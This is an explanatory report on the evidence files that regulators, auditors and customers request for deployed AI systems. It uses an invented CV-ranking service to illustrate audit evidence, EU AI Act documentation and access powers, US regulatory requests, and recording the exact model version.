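# Evidence files for deployed AI systems: what regulators and auditors ask for

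## What an evidence file for one AI system is

An evidence file is the set of dated, attributable records that an organisation keeps about one deployed AI system so that an outsider can check the organisation's claims about it. Sellers of compliance software often call the same thing an "audit-ready evidence bundle". A stranger can learn from a good file what the system is, what risks people found in it, how they tested it, what it did in use and who vouches for it.

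"AI system" here means the whole product in use: one or more models, their prompts, tools, filters, data sources and interface, and the human procedures around them. A model is a trained component of the system, and another company often supplies it.

### An example: a CV-ranking service

The following case, including its companies and figures, is invented. A small vendor sells a service that ranks job applicants. The current version, release 2.4, went into use on 1 September 2026 at an employer that receives 40,000 applications a year. The vendor has no language model of its own and pays another company for access to one. When an applicant uploads a CV, the vendor's software extracts the text and removes the name, photograph and date of birth. It sends the rest to the language model with the job description and a fixed prompt (written instructions) to return a score from 0 to 100 and a short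 reason. Recruiters at the employer see the applicants in order of score. Under the employer's hiring procedure, a recruiter must open every application and confirm the decision by hand before the employer rejects anyone. This step is a control, a measure meant to reduce a risk.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines two roles that matter throughout this report. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The vendor is the provider of the ranking service, and the employer is its deployer. The company behind the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model rather than the service. If the employer had built the ranker for itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

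The file for release 2.4 has five parts, and no single company can fill all of them.

| Part | What it holds for release 2.4 | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity record | Release number, name and version of the language model, prompt, filter settings, intended purpose | Vendor, with details from the model's supplier |
| Risk and impact assessments | What could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, what the companies do about it, and how the ranking affects applicants | Vendor and employer |
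| Test records | Results of a fixed set of tests on this release, with dates and with the failures | Mostly the vendor |
| Logs | Which applications the service scored, when and with what result, and what the recruiters then did | Vendor and employer |
| Attestations | Statements that someone vouches for | Management, an outside auditor, or a machine that signs records |

### Why the file covers a system

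An evidence file that covers only the language model would miss the risks that depend on how a product uses it. The same model can draft emails in one product and rank CVs in another. A clumsy email draft takes its sender a minute to fix, but a skewed ranking can lose an applicant a job, and the applicant may never find out why.

The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Recital 97 treats models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. However, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found the boundary between the two ambiguous in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, collecting 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters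 and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

The distinction between a system and its underlying model has mattered in real disputes. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the model because parts they had added led the model to produce the material. A file about the model alone would have missed this cause. But in Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which they also discuss, the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had gathered personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. A system's file therefore needs at least some information from the model's supplier, which a small vendor may struggle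 to get.

An AI system's risk depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, warns that similar models can present different risks at different banks, and that even a sound and accurate model becomes risky when misapplied. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool that ranks candidates from their CVs as high-risk if its scores are the primary input to the decision, but leave some other employment uses outside that class. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that the classification does not change merely because a recruiter formally makes the final decision. The example service would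 very probably count as high-risk, and the Act's main duties for that class start on 2 December 2027.

A company could keep one file for everything it does with AI, and some material, such as staff training or the rules for approving changes, does belong at that level. But good general practices prove little about a particular product. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) makes this point about drug factories. A manufacturer that checks its production software as a platform still does not know whether a given production record contains the right calculations, so it has to check the software for its intended use.

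Keeping a separate file for each system can miss risks that systems share. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail together. If ten employers rank applicants with services that share one language model, the same applicant may lose out at all ten, and none of the ten files would show it.

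### From a claim to a conclusion

An auditor tests a claim by comparing evidence with criteria and reaching a conclusion. Accountants call the claim an assertion, which *AT Section 101* defines as a declaration about whether the subject matter conforms to the chosen criteria. This attestation standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the other terms. Criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own procedures. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria. Comparing the two gives findings of conformity or nonconformity, and the conclusion is the overall result once the auditor has considered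 all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter opened every application and confirmed every rejection between 1 September and 30 November 2026. The criterion is the employer's own hiring procedure. It received about 10,000 applications in those three months and rejected 8,500. The auditor takes the list of rejected applicants from the employer's personnel database rather than the ranking service, because the service's list could omit the cases that bypassed its controls. The auditor picks 60 names at random and looks each one up in the service's log. Fifty-eight entries show a recruiter opening the application and confirming the rejection, while the other two show a rejection but no action by a recruiter.

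The auditor found a nonconformity in two cases, so the claim about "every" rejection is false. The auditor's conclusion about the whole control depends on the cause. If both applicants disappeared when someone used a bulk command to close a filled vacancy, the auditor will want to see every other use of that command.

An examination's conclusion depends heavily on who picks the criterion. If the employer had promised a *careful* reading of each application, a log of clicks would be very little evidence that it kept that promise. AI still has no single agreed set of criteria. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before an examination, in which the vendor works out its own risks and so helps to determine the criteria. Anyone reading a favourable conclusion should therefore look up the criterion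 first.

### Policies, records and what makes a record good

A record is evidence that somebody did something at a given time, while a policy is a rule about what people should do. *Record*, a lexicon entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats the definition of a record in the 2015 edition of the quality standard ISO 9000 as a document with observations, results achieved or "evidence of activities performed".

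The employer's hiring procedure is a policy, and an auditor who receives only the policy learns what the employer intended when it adopted the procedure. A log entry is a record. For example, one entry shows that recruiter 07 opened application 4417, which release 2.4 had scored 38, at 10:41 on 14 October 2026, and that the rejection was confirmed at 10:44. The file needs both, because without the policy nobody could tell whether the entry describes correct behaviour.

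Drug regulators have thought harder than most about when to trust such an entry, because their inspectors kept finding unreliable records. The FDA wants data to be attributable, legible, recorded at the time of the work, original (or a true copy) and accurate. It also wants the context needed to understand the data. In its example, the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. The context may also include the date, the instrument and the person who ran the test. For an AI system, it should include the version too. A score of 38 from release 2.3 may not apply to a later release, because the vendor may have changed the prompt or moved to a newer language model.

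Attribution means that the entry identifies a particular person or, for an automatic step, a particular process. If ten recruiters share one login, the entry doesn't show which of them made it. Timing matters because an entry that a recruiter fills in from memory at the end of the month is a reconstruction, even if the recruiter is honest.

Completeness is harder because vendors may want to show a clean file. Under the FDA guidance, a laboratory that discards a test result on good scientific grounds must still keep that result in the full record, with the investigation that justified discarding it. By the same rule, if release 2.4 failed its first bias test and passed the second, the vendor keeps both runs in the file and explains what changed. An audit trail protects the file against tampering. It is a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated record that shows who created, changed or deleted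 an entry.

A record with all these qualities is still useless if nobody can find it. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for institutions that archive digital material, lists usability as one mark of a trustworthy record, meaning that people must be able to locate the record in good time and that it should link to related records. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) blames failed audit preparation more on broken links between requirements, controls and evidence than on missing documents. It proposes giving each run of a system an identifier and attaching every piece of evidence to that identifier. The paper tries this design on an illustrative case rather than a body of real audits, so its diagnosis is plausible but unmeasured.

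### Enough evidence, and the right kind

*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to collect evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more as the risk rises. Appropriateness refers to its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

Suppose all 60 sampled entries had shown a recruiter's confirmation. If a share *p* of all rejections lacked one, the chance of drawing 60 confirmed entries in a row would be roughly (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.049. At the usual 95 percent confidence, a sample with no unconfirmed entries would therefore still be compatible with about 400 unconfirmed rejections among the 8,500. It would be strong evidence that most rejections were confirmed, but weak evidence that every one was. Since the log is electronic, the auditor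 might as well check all 8,500.

Checking all 8,500 log entries would not make the evidence more relevant. The log shows that a recruiter opened an application and clicked. If the typical gap between the two events is four seconds, the entries provide little evidence that recruiters read the applications. The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

Reliability depends largely on where evidence comes from. Under the same standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source than from inside the company, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than second hand. Asking the recruiters whether they read the applications is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching one of them work for a morning helps, but it covers only that morning, and people behave differently when someone is watching.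 When a company passes on documents from others, the auditor also has to consider whether the company altered them. This applies to the vendor, which will probably hand over test results from the language model's supplier.

The PCAOB wrote these rules for financial audits, so some details may not fit software, but the central test still applies. According to CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, accountants also base their opinions on "sufficient appropriate evidence" when they examine other subject matter.

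### Who reads the file

A regulator (under the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority) reads the file to check whether the system complies with the law. A notified body is an independent assessor designated under the Act to test, inspect or certify products before they reach the market. A certification auditor checks whether a company's policies and processes meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, and uses individual systems' files to see whether those processes work in practice. A public accountant examines controls against published criteria and signs an opinion, for instance in a SOC 2 report on security and related matters. A customer reads the file before buying, or audits the supplier during the contract.

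These readers ask different companies for different evidence. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, told the Journal of Accountancy that she expects examinations of how well a system functions to take place mostly at developers, and examinations of deployers to focus on governance. In the example, the vendor would have to show examiners its test records, and the employer would have to show them its records of what recruiters did.

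### Where the form comes from

Manufacturers of machinery, toys and medical devices in Europe have long had to compile technical files, with design documents, risk analyses and test reports, before they put the CE mark on a product. Evidence files for AI systems take from this practice the idea that a file belongs to one product and exists before anyone asks for it.

Banks added independent criticism of their models. US guidance on model risk from 2011 shaped how banks document and validate the models they use to make decisions. The Federal Reserve and other regulators replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance describes an inventory of models, checks of their design, comparison of their outputs with real outcomes, and "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to force a change. It excludes generative AI on the grounds that the technology is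 new and changing quickly, so a bank that bought the CV-ranking service would have to work out its own controls for the language model inside it.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and other machine learning researchers proposed the model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and reports its performance, separately for different groups of people where possible. A card for the language model behind release 2.4 would be worth including in the file, but its writers could not have known about the vendor's prompt, the filter or the employer's recruiters.

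## Who can ask for the file, and what they may see

Some people who ask for an evidence file can compel a company to hand it over, while others see only what the company agrees to show them. In the European Union, the AI Act will give regulators wide access to the records of high-risk systems. The United States has no comparable federal law, so American regulators mostly rely on older powers over banks, insurers and misleading claims. Some states have added their own rules.

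### The EU dates, and systems already in use

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

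The CV-ranking service belongs to the first group, but release 2.4 went into use on 1 September 2026. The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The vendor could even sell release 2.4 to new employers in 2028 without the Act's documentation if the design stayed the same.

This exemption will probably not last long for the vendor, which rents its language model and will have to switch to another when the supplier retires it. Smaller changes are harder to judge. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the threshold as a substantial modification, which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment. Release 2.4 never had such an assessment, so the vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a rewritten prompt qualifies.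 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them.

A provider may also conclude that its product falls outside the high-risk class even though it is used in a listed area. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the product, and that authorities can ask for this assessment. The provider must also register the product in an EU database. The European Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but the legislators kept it.

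### What the provider has to write down

*Article 11* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents under nine headings.

| Annex IV heading | What it could hold for the CV-ranking service |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, release number and its relation to earlier releases, user interface, instructions for the employer |
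| 2. Elements and development | How the prompt, filters and bought-in language model fit together; design choices; data; signed and dated test reports; security measures |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Limits of the ranking, its accuracy for particular groups of applicants, foreseeable harms, human oversight |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measure of a good ranking suits this use |
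| 5. Risk management | How the vendor finds and reduces risks |
| 6. Changes | What the vendor has altered over the system's life |
| 7. Standards | The European standards that the vendor applied, or how else it met the requirements |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the vendor's signed statement that the system complies |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the vendor checks performance once employers use the service |

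The fourth heading matters when, for example, a vendor reports that its scores agree with recruiters' past decisions in 90 percent of cases. If those recruiters favoured some groups of applicants, high agreement could mean that the service has reproduced their bias, and the vendor would have to explain why agreement is still an appropriate measure.

Annex IV covers the provider's side of the evidence file. It includes test logs, but no record of how a recruiter handled a particular application. An authority that wants to know whether people actually review the rankings will have to ask the employer.

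Smaller companies can provide the same elements in less detail. Those that do must use a form that the Commission has to draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. The Omnibus extended this option, previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises, to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The simplified form saves a small vendor some writing, but the vendor still has to run the tests and assess the risks.

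The provider must keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists what else the provider must keep for that long: the documentation of its quality management system, the declaration of conformity and, where a notified body took part, that body's decisions and the changes it approved. If a provider first sells a release in January 2028, it must keep the file until January 2038. By then, the supplier of the release's language model will almost certainly have withdrawn the model, so a regulator could still read the test reports but could not repeat the tests.

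### Self-assessment or an outside body

The vendor of the CV-ranking service assesses its own product. Hiring falls under point 4 of Annex III, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that providers of systems under points 2 to 8 follow an "internal control" procedure without a notified body. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine the technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, and verify that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

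Nobody outside the vendor has to read the file before the first employer buys the service. If the vendor has misjudged a bias test, an authority may discover the mistake only years later, after the system has ranked many thousands of applicants. But compulsory outside review would add cost and delay for every small vendor, and Europe is still building its supply of qualified assessors.

Among the Annex III uses, only the biometric ones in point 1, such as remote identification by face, can require a notified body. Providers of those systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied European standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.

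AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law. If that law requires an outside body to assess a medical device, the same body also checks the AI requirements. If the law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The European Union has let existing notified bodies for such products assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation will state the kinds of AI the body is competent to assess, with a separate code for generative systems.

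### What European authorities may see

A national market surveillance authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act, including a rejected applicant, may complain. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also notes a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. This right gives the applicant an account of how the ranking affected the decision, but not access to the file.

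The authority itself sees much more. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must give it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its work. It can ask for remote access, for example through a programming interface. The general EU law on product surveillance also lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to use that power remotely. An official could in principle open an account with the vendor under another name, upload pairs of CVs that differ in only one detail, and compare the scores.

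Source code has stronger protection. An authority can obtain it only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has already exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. The authority must also keep what it obtains confidential. The CV-ranking service's code would probably be of limited use anyway, because much of the ranking depends on the language model's parameters, which the vendor doesn't hold, and on a prompt that belongs in the ordinary documentation.

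The same problem affects training data. The vendor can hand over the CVs it used for testing, but not the data used to train the language model, which the supplier kept. If a national authority suspects that the model's training skewed a ranking, it may need help from the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also use the file. An equality body investigating discrimination in hiring, for example, can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation it needs, and the authority must obtain it from the vendor or employer if necessary. The European Union changed the procedure in 2026 so that requests under the Act go through that authority. A rights body can still approach the company directly if another law gives it that power.

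The employer, as a deployer, has its own duties to cooperate with the authorities and to keep the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months. These duties are in the articles reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also send the authority the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment. The example employer is an ordinary private company, so it does not have this duty.

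### When the AI Office asks instead

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The example vendor deals with a national authority because it buys its language model from someone else. If the model's supplier launched its own CV ranker, the AI Office would supervise that product.

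Under the Omnibus, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or books during an inspection. They can also order a company to preserve everything they consider necessary for judging compliance, which can include logs the company would otherwise delete after six months.

The AI Office may request information informally or by a formal decision. A company can decline an informal request, but if it replies, the answer must be correct and not misleading. In both cases the AI Office sets the deadline. Article 74 sets no standard deadline for answering national authorities, so a company can't assume it will have a month to assemble a file.

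If a company ignores a formal decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If it finds a breach, it can also charge the company for the cost of supervision. It cannot impose penalties more than five years after the infringement ends. A provider must keep its documents for ten years, twice as long, perhaps because a system can stay in use for years after its first sale.

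### Missing papers and false answers

Under the Act, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse. This applies to a provider that never drew up the required documentation. The maximum is lower, at €7.5 million or 1 percent, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that the lower maximum also applies to answers given to notified bodies.

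The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The European Union also gave small mid-caps the lower figure. If the example vendor has a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined up to €120,000 for missing documentation and €40,000 for a misleading reply. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million and €20 million for the same failures.

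The maximum fine is higher for a missing file than for a dishonest answer. A company that lies about its documentation has usually broken the duty to keep it as well, so it still faces the higher maximum. National authorities have to consider the circumstances of each case when they set the fine.

### What the model's supplier must document

Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not delay them. Article 53 of the Act requires two sets of documents. The AI Office and national authorities can request the first, which describes the model's architecture and size, how the company trained and tested it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The second is for companies that build products on the model, and explains what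 the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it.

Suppliers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its supplier must document evaluations and adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Suppliers of open-source models don't have to produce the two sets of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

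The CV-ranking vendor receives only the set for product builders, which may be too general for its file. A supplier can truthfully report that its model summarises documents well without having tested whether it scores nurses and engineers consistently. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that legislators added this duty to the breaches that can lead to a fine. A small vendor still has little bargaining power against a large model company, but it can now point out that the supplier also risks a penalty.

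Under the law, a customer that turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. An employer that builds its own CV ranker from a general chatbot should therefore read the chatbot's terms first, because it may have to write the file without the supplier's help.

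The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 gives it a separate power to request documentation and information (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). Suppliers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

### Insurance regulators in the United States

American insurance regulators have come closest to a standard request for AI records. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the states, wrote a questionnaire called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Regulators in 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, tried it on insurers from March to September 2026. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes four exhibits:

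| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | How much AI it uses |
| B | Its framework for governing AI and assessing the risks |
| C | Details of its high-risk AI systems |
| D | Details of the data that the systems use |

Only Exhibit C resembles an evidence file for a single system. Exhibits A and B show how well the insurer knows and manages its AI as a whole. An industry letter in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* recommends deleting Exhibit D because insurers would have to collect the data by hand and some questions are unclear. The complaint is self-interested, but it also suggests that some insurers cannot easily say what data their systems use.

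Advisers disagree about how seriously to take the pilot. The chief executive of an AI company, writing in Coverager (2026), calls it a preview rather than a test that an insurer can pass or fail. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* recommends treating a request as an early examination, since the answers may affect which risks examiners look at later. Foley's advice seems safer, because under the NAIC's plan for the pilot (2026), states remained free to take other regulatory action on AI.

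*The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), by Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, reports that the tool is now formally called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The NAIC planned to revise it in September and October 2026 and consider adopting it in November. State regulators can choose whether to use the exhibits. Their power to demand an insurer's records comes from their states' examination laws, which also set the deadline for answering and the penalty for a false answer.

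### Bank examiners

Bank examiners can inspect a bank's model records during ordinary supervision, without needing to suspect a breach. They now work from the April 2026 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also covers models that a bank bought. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. A thin file therefore does not by itself break a rule, although examiners can still criticise how the bank manages the risk. However, a separate federal statute makes it a crime to falsify a bank's books to deceive its regulators.

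Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance excludes both generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. It still covers other AI models, such as a conventional credit-scoring model.

### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed what was then the broadest AI law of any American state. On 14 May 2026 it replaced that law with a narrower one about automated decision-making technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

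Colorado's new law requires companies to write much less about the system itself. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments. Their duties now centre on individual decisions that a tool materially influenced. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists notice before use, a plain-language explanation, correction of wrong data, human review and records kept for three years.

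If the example employer hires in Colorado, it will need to show what it told an applicant and how a person reconsidered a rejection. The vendor's bias tests may help it in a discrimination case, but Colorado's legislators have dropped the assessment where those tests would obviously have belonged. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish the results of a yearly bias audit for comparable hiring tools.

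Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. EPIC, a privacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue companies under the law and that many industries are exempt. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, so employers have had little time to design their records around those rules.

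### Attorneys general and other investigators

A state attorney general can ask for AI records without an AI-specific law. Consumer-protection statutes commonly allow the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Attorneys general usually issue one when they suspect that a company misled people. The demand lists the documents and sets the deadline, and the company can ask a court to narrow it.

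According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, attorneys general, federal agencies and private plaintiffs all want to know what a company claimed about its system, what the system did, what evidence supported the claim and what the company knew when the risk materialised. If the vendor had advertised the CV ranker as "free of bias", an investigator would ask for the tests behind that claim and their dates, because a test run after the advertisement would not show that the vendor had grounds for the claim when it made it. The failed first run that the vendor kept in its file would look bad, but deleting it after a demand arrived would be far worse.

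The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, allows the attorney general to demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance measures, known limitations and monitoring after release. Most of these items also appear in Annex IV of the EU AI Act, though Texas accepts high-level descriptions for several of them.

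State AI laws may not last, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override many of them. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the proposal would leave states their traditional powers over fraud and consumer protection. States are therefore likely to keep the power to request the file when they investigate misleading claims, even if Congress removes the newer rules.

### Customers and insurers

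Customers have no general legal right to inspect a supplier's file, but they can refuse to buy. Large employers can ask for test summaries and audit reports before signing, and can negotiate a contract that gives them a right to further records. A small customer will probably have to accept whatever the supplier already publishes.

Governments can also use their purchasing power to obtain evidence. In Executive Order N-5-26, California's governor told two state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Vendors may have to attest to and explain their safeguards against harmful bias, among other things. Insurers that cover businesses against AI failures also increasingly examine the technology before they offer a policy, according to Lowenstein Sandler. An applicant can withhold its records but may then pay more or be refused cover.

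### Where the requests agree and differ

| Who asks | What starts the request | What the asker can see | If records are missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authority | Its own checks or a complaint | Technical documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover for missing documentation and 1 percent for false answers, or the fixed amounts |
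| EU AI Office | The same, for systems under its supervision | The same, with detailed powers of inspection | The same fines, and daily penalties for delay |
| US bank examiner | Ordinary supervision | Records of how the bank chose, checked and monitored its models | Criticism from examiners; prosecution for deliberate falsification |
| US state insurance regulator | An examination or the 2026 pilot | Answers to the four exhibits and supporting records | Depends on the state's examination law |
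| Colorado's attorney general, from 2027 | A suspected breach | Notices, explanations and records of decisions | Action by the attorney general only |
| Other attorneys general | Suspected deception | Documents that the demand lists | A court order, and a weaker defence |
| Customer | A purchase or a contract | Whatever the contract allows | A lost sale or a contract claim |

Lowenstein Sandler argues that everyone who can ask for the file now converges on a "single standard", which is proof of what a system did, who authorised it, what the organisation knew and how it responded. The law firm's reading of many different rules goes too far. An EU authority can examine whether a ranking system was well designed even if it has never harmed anyone. Colorado's attorney general will mostly care about how a company treated particular people, and an insurance regulator who reads Exhibit B wants to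 know about the whole company.

Nearly everyone who requests the file wants records of what the system was for, how it was tested, which problems the company found and what it did about them. A vendor that keeps these records by release and date can answer most requests from one file, adding the parts that only one requester wants, such as the EU declaration of conformity or the notices for applicants in Colorado.

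The vendor must keep its EU documentation for 10 years, but the employer may delete its logs after six months unless another law requires more. If an authority investigates a rejection three years later, it could find a complete description of the ranking service but no record of how the service scored the applicant. The employer can avoid this by agreeing with the vendor to keep logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows, before either of them deletes any.

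## Recording exactly which system and version the file describes

The identity record shows which version of an AI system the rest of the evidence file describes. If a test report identifies the system only as "the CV ranker", an auditor cannot tell whether the report applies to the release that scored a particular applicant.

### The record for release 2.4

A release number alone does not identify the CV-ranking service, because the model's supplier and the employer can each change parts of it without the vendor issuing a new release. The identity record therefore lists the parts one by one. With invented details, it could look like this:

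| Item | Entry for release 2.4 |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Rank outside applicants against a job description, to set the order in which recruiters read applications; not for automatic rejection or for promotions |
| Users | Recruiters at the employer who have completed the vendor's training |
| Release | 2.4, in use since 1 September 2026; replaces 2.3, with a new prompt and a newer language model |
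| Language model | "Corvid 3", snapshot of 15 June 2026, rented from its supplier |
| Prompt | Version 17, full text attached, with its fingerprint |
| Retrieval data | None; the model receives only the CV text and the job description |
| Tools | None; the model cannot search the web or run other software |
| Filters | Version 6; removes name, photograph and date of birth |
| Other software | CV text extractor, version 5.1 |
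| Settings | Temperature 0; scores from 0 to 100; no cut-off score |
| Hosting | Vendor's servers in Dublin, supplier's servers in Frankfurt |
| Connected systems | Employer's personnel database; no other AI system |
| Human review | A recruiter opens every application and confirms every rejection, under the hiring procedure of 20 August 2026 |
| Confirmed by | Vendor's head of engineering and employer's head of recruitment, 31 August 2026 |

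Retrieval data are documents that a system looks up and adds to the prompt. The temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. The vendor writes "none" for retrieval data and tools because an empty row could also mean that nobody checked.

The prompt's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so an auditor can check that the prompt in the file matches the one on the vendor's servers.

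The intended purpose needs particular care because, under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, it depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation together. If the vendor's website recommends the service for choosing whom to promote, a regulator could treat promotion as an intended purpose despite the entry in the record. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that providers are responsible for describing the purpose clearly and unambiguously.

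An employer's settings may also change a system's risks, even if nobody has touched its code or training data. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a personnel department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's configuration screen. If two employers use release 2.4 with different cut-offs, each needs its own record of the settings and the human review.

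### When a supplier changes the model behind its name

A supplier may offer a model under a general name, which refers to the current version, and under dated names, which refer to particular snapshots. Suppose the vendor had used the general name "Corvid 3". The vendor tests release 2.4 on 18 August 2026, with good results. On 25 August the supplier switches the name to new weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The service goes into use on 1 September. The test report is genuine, but it describes a model that never ranked a real applicant, and the vendor can't detect the problem from its own code, which hasn't changed.

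Such a change can be large. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84 percent in the March version to 51 percent in the June version. An update may instead improve a model, but the August test would still be out of date.

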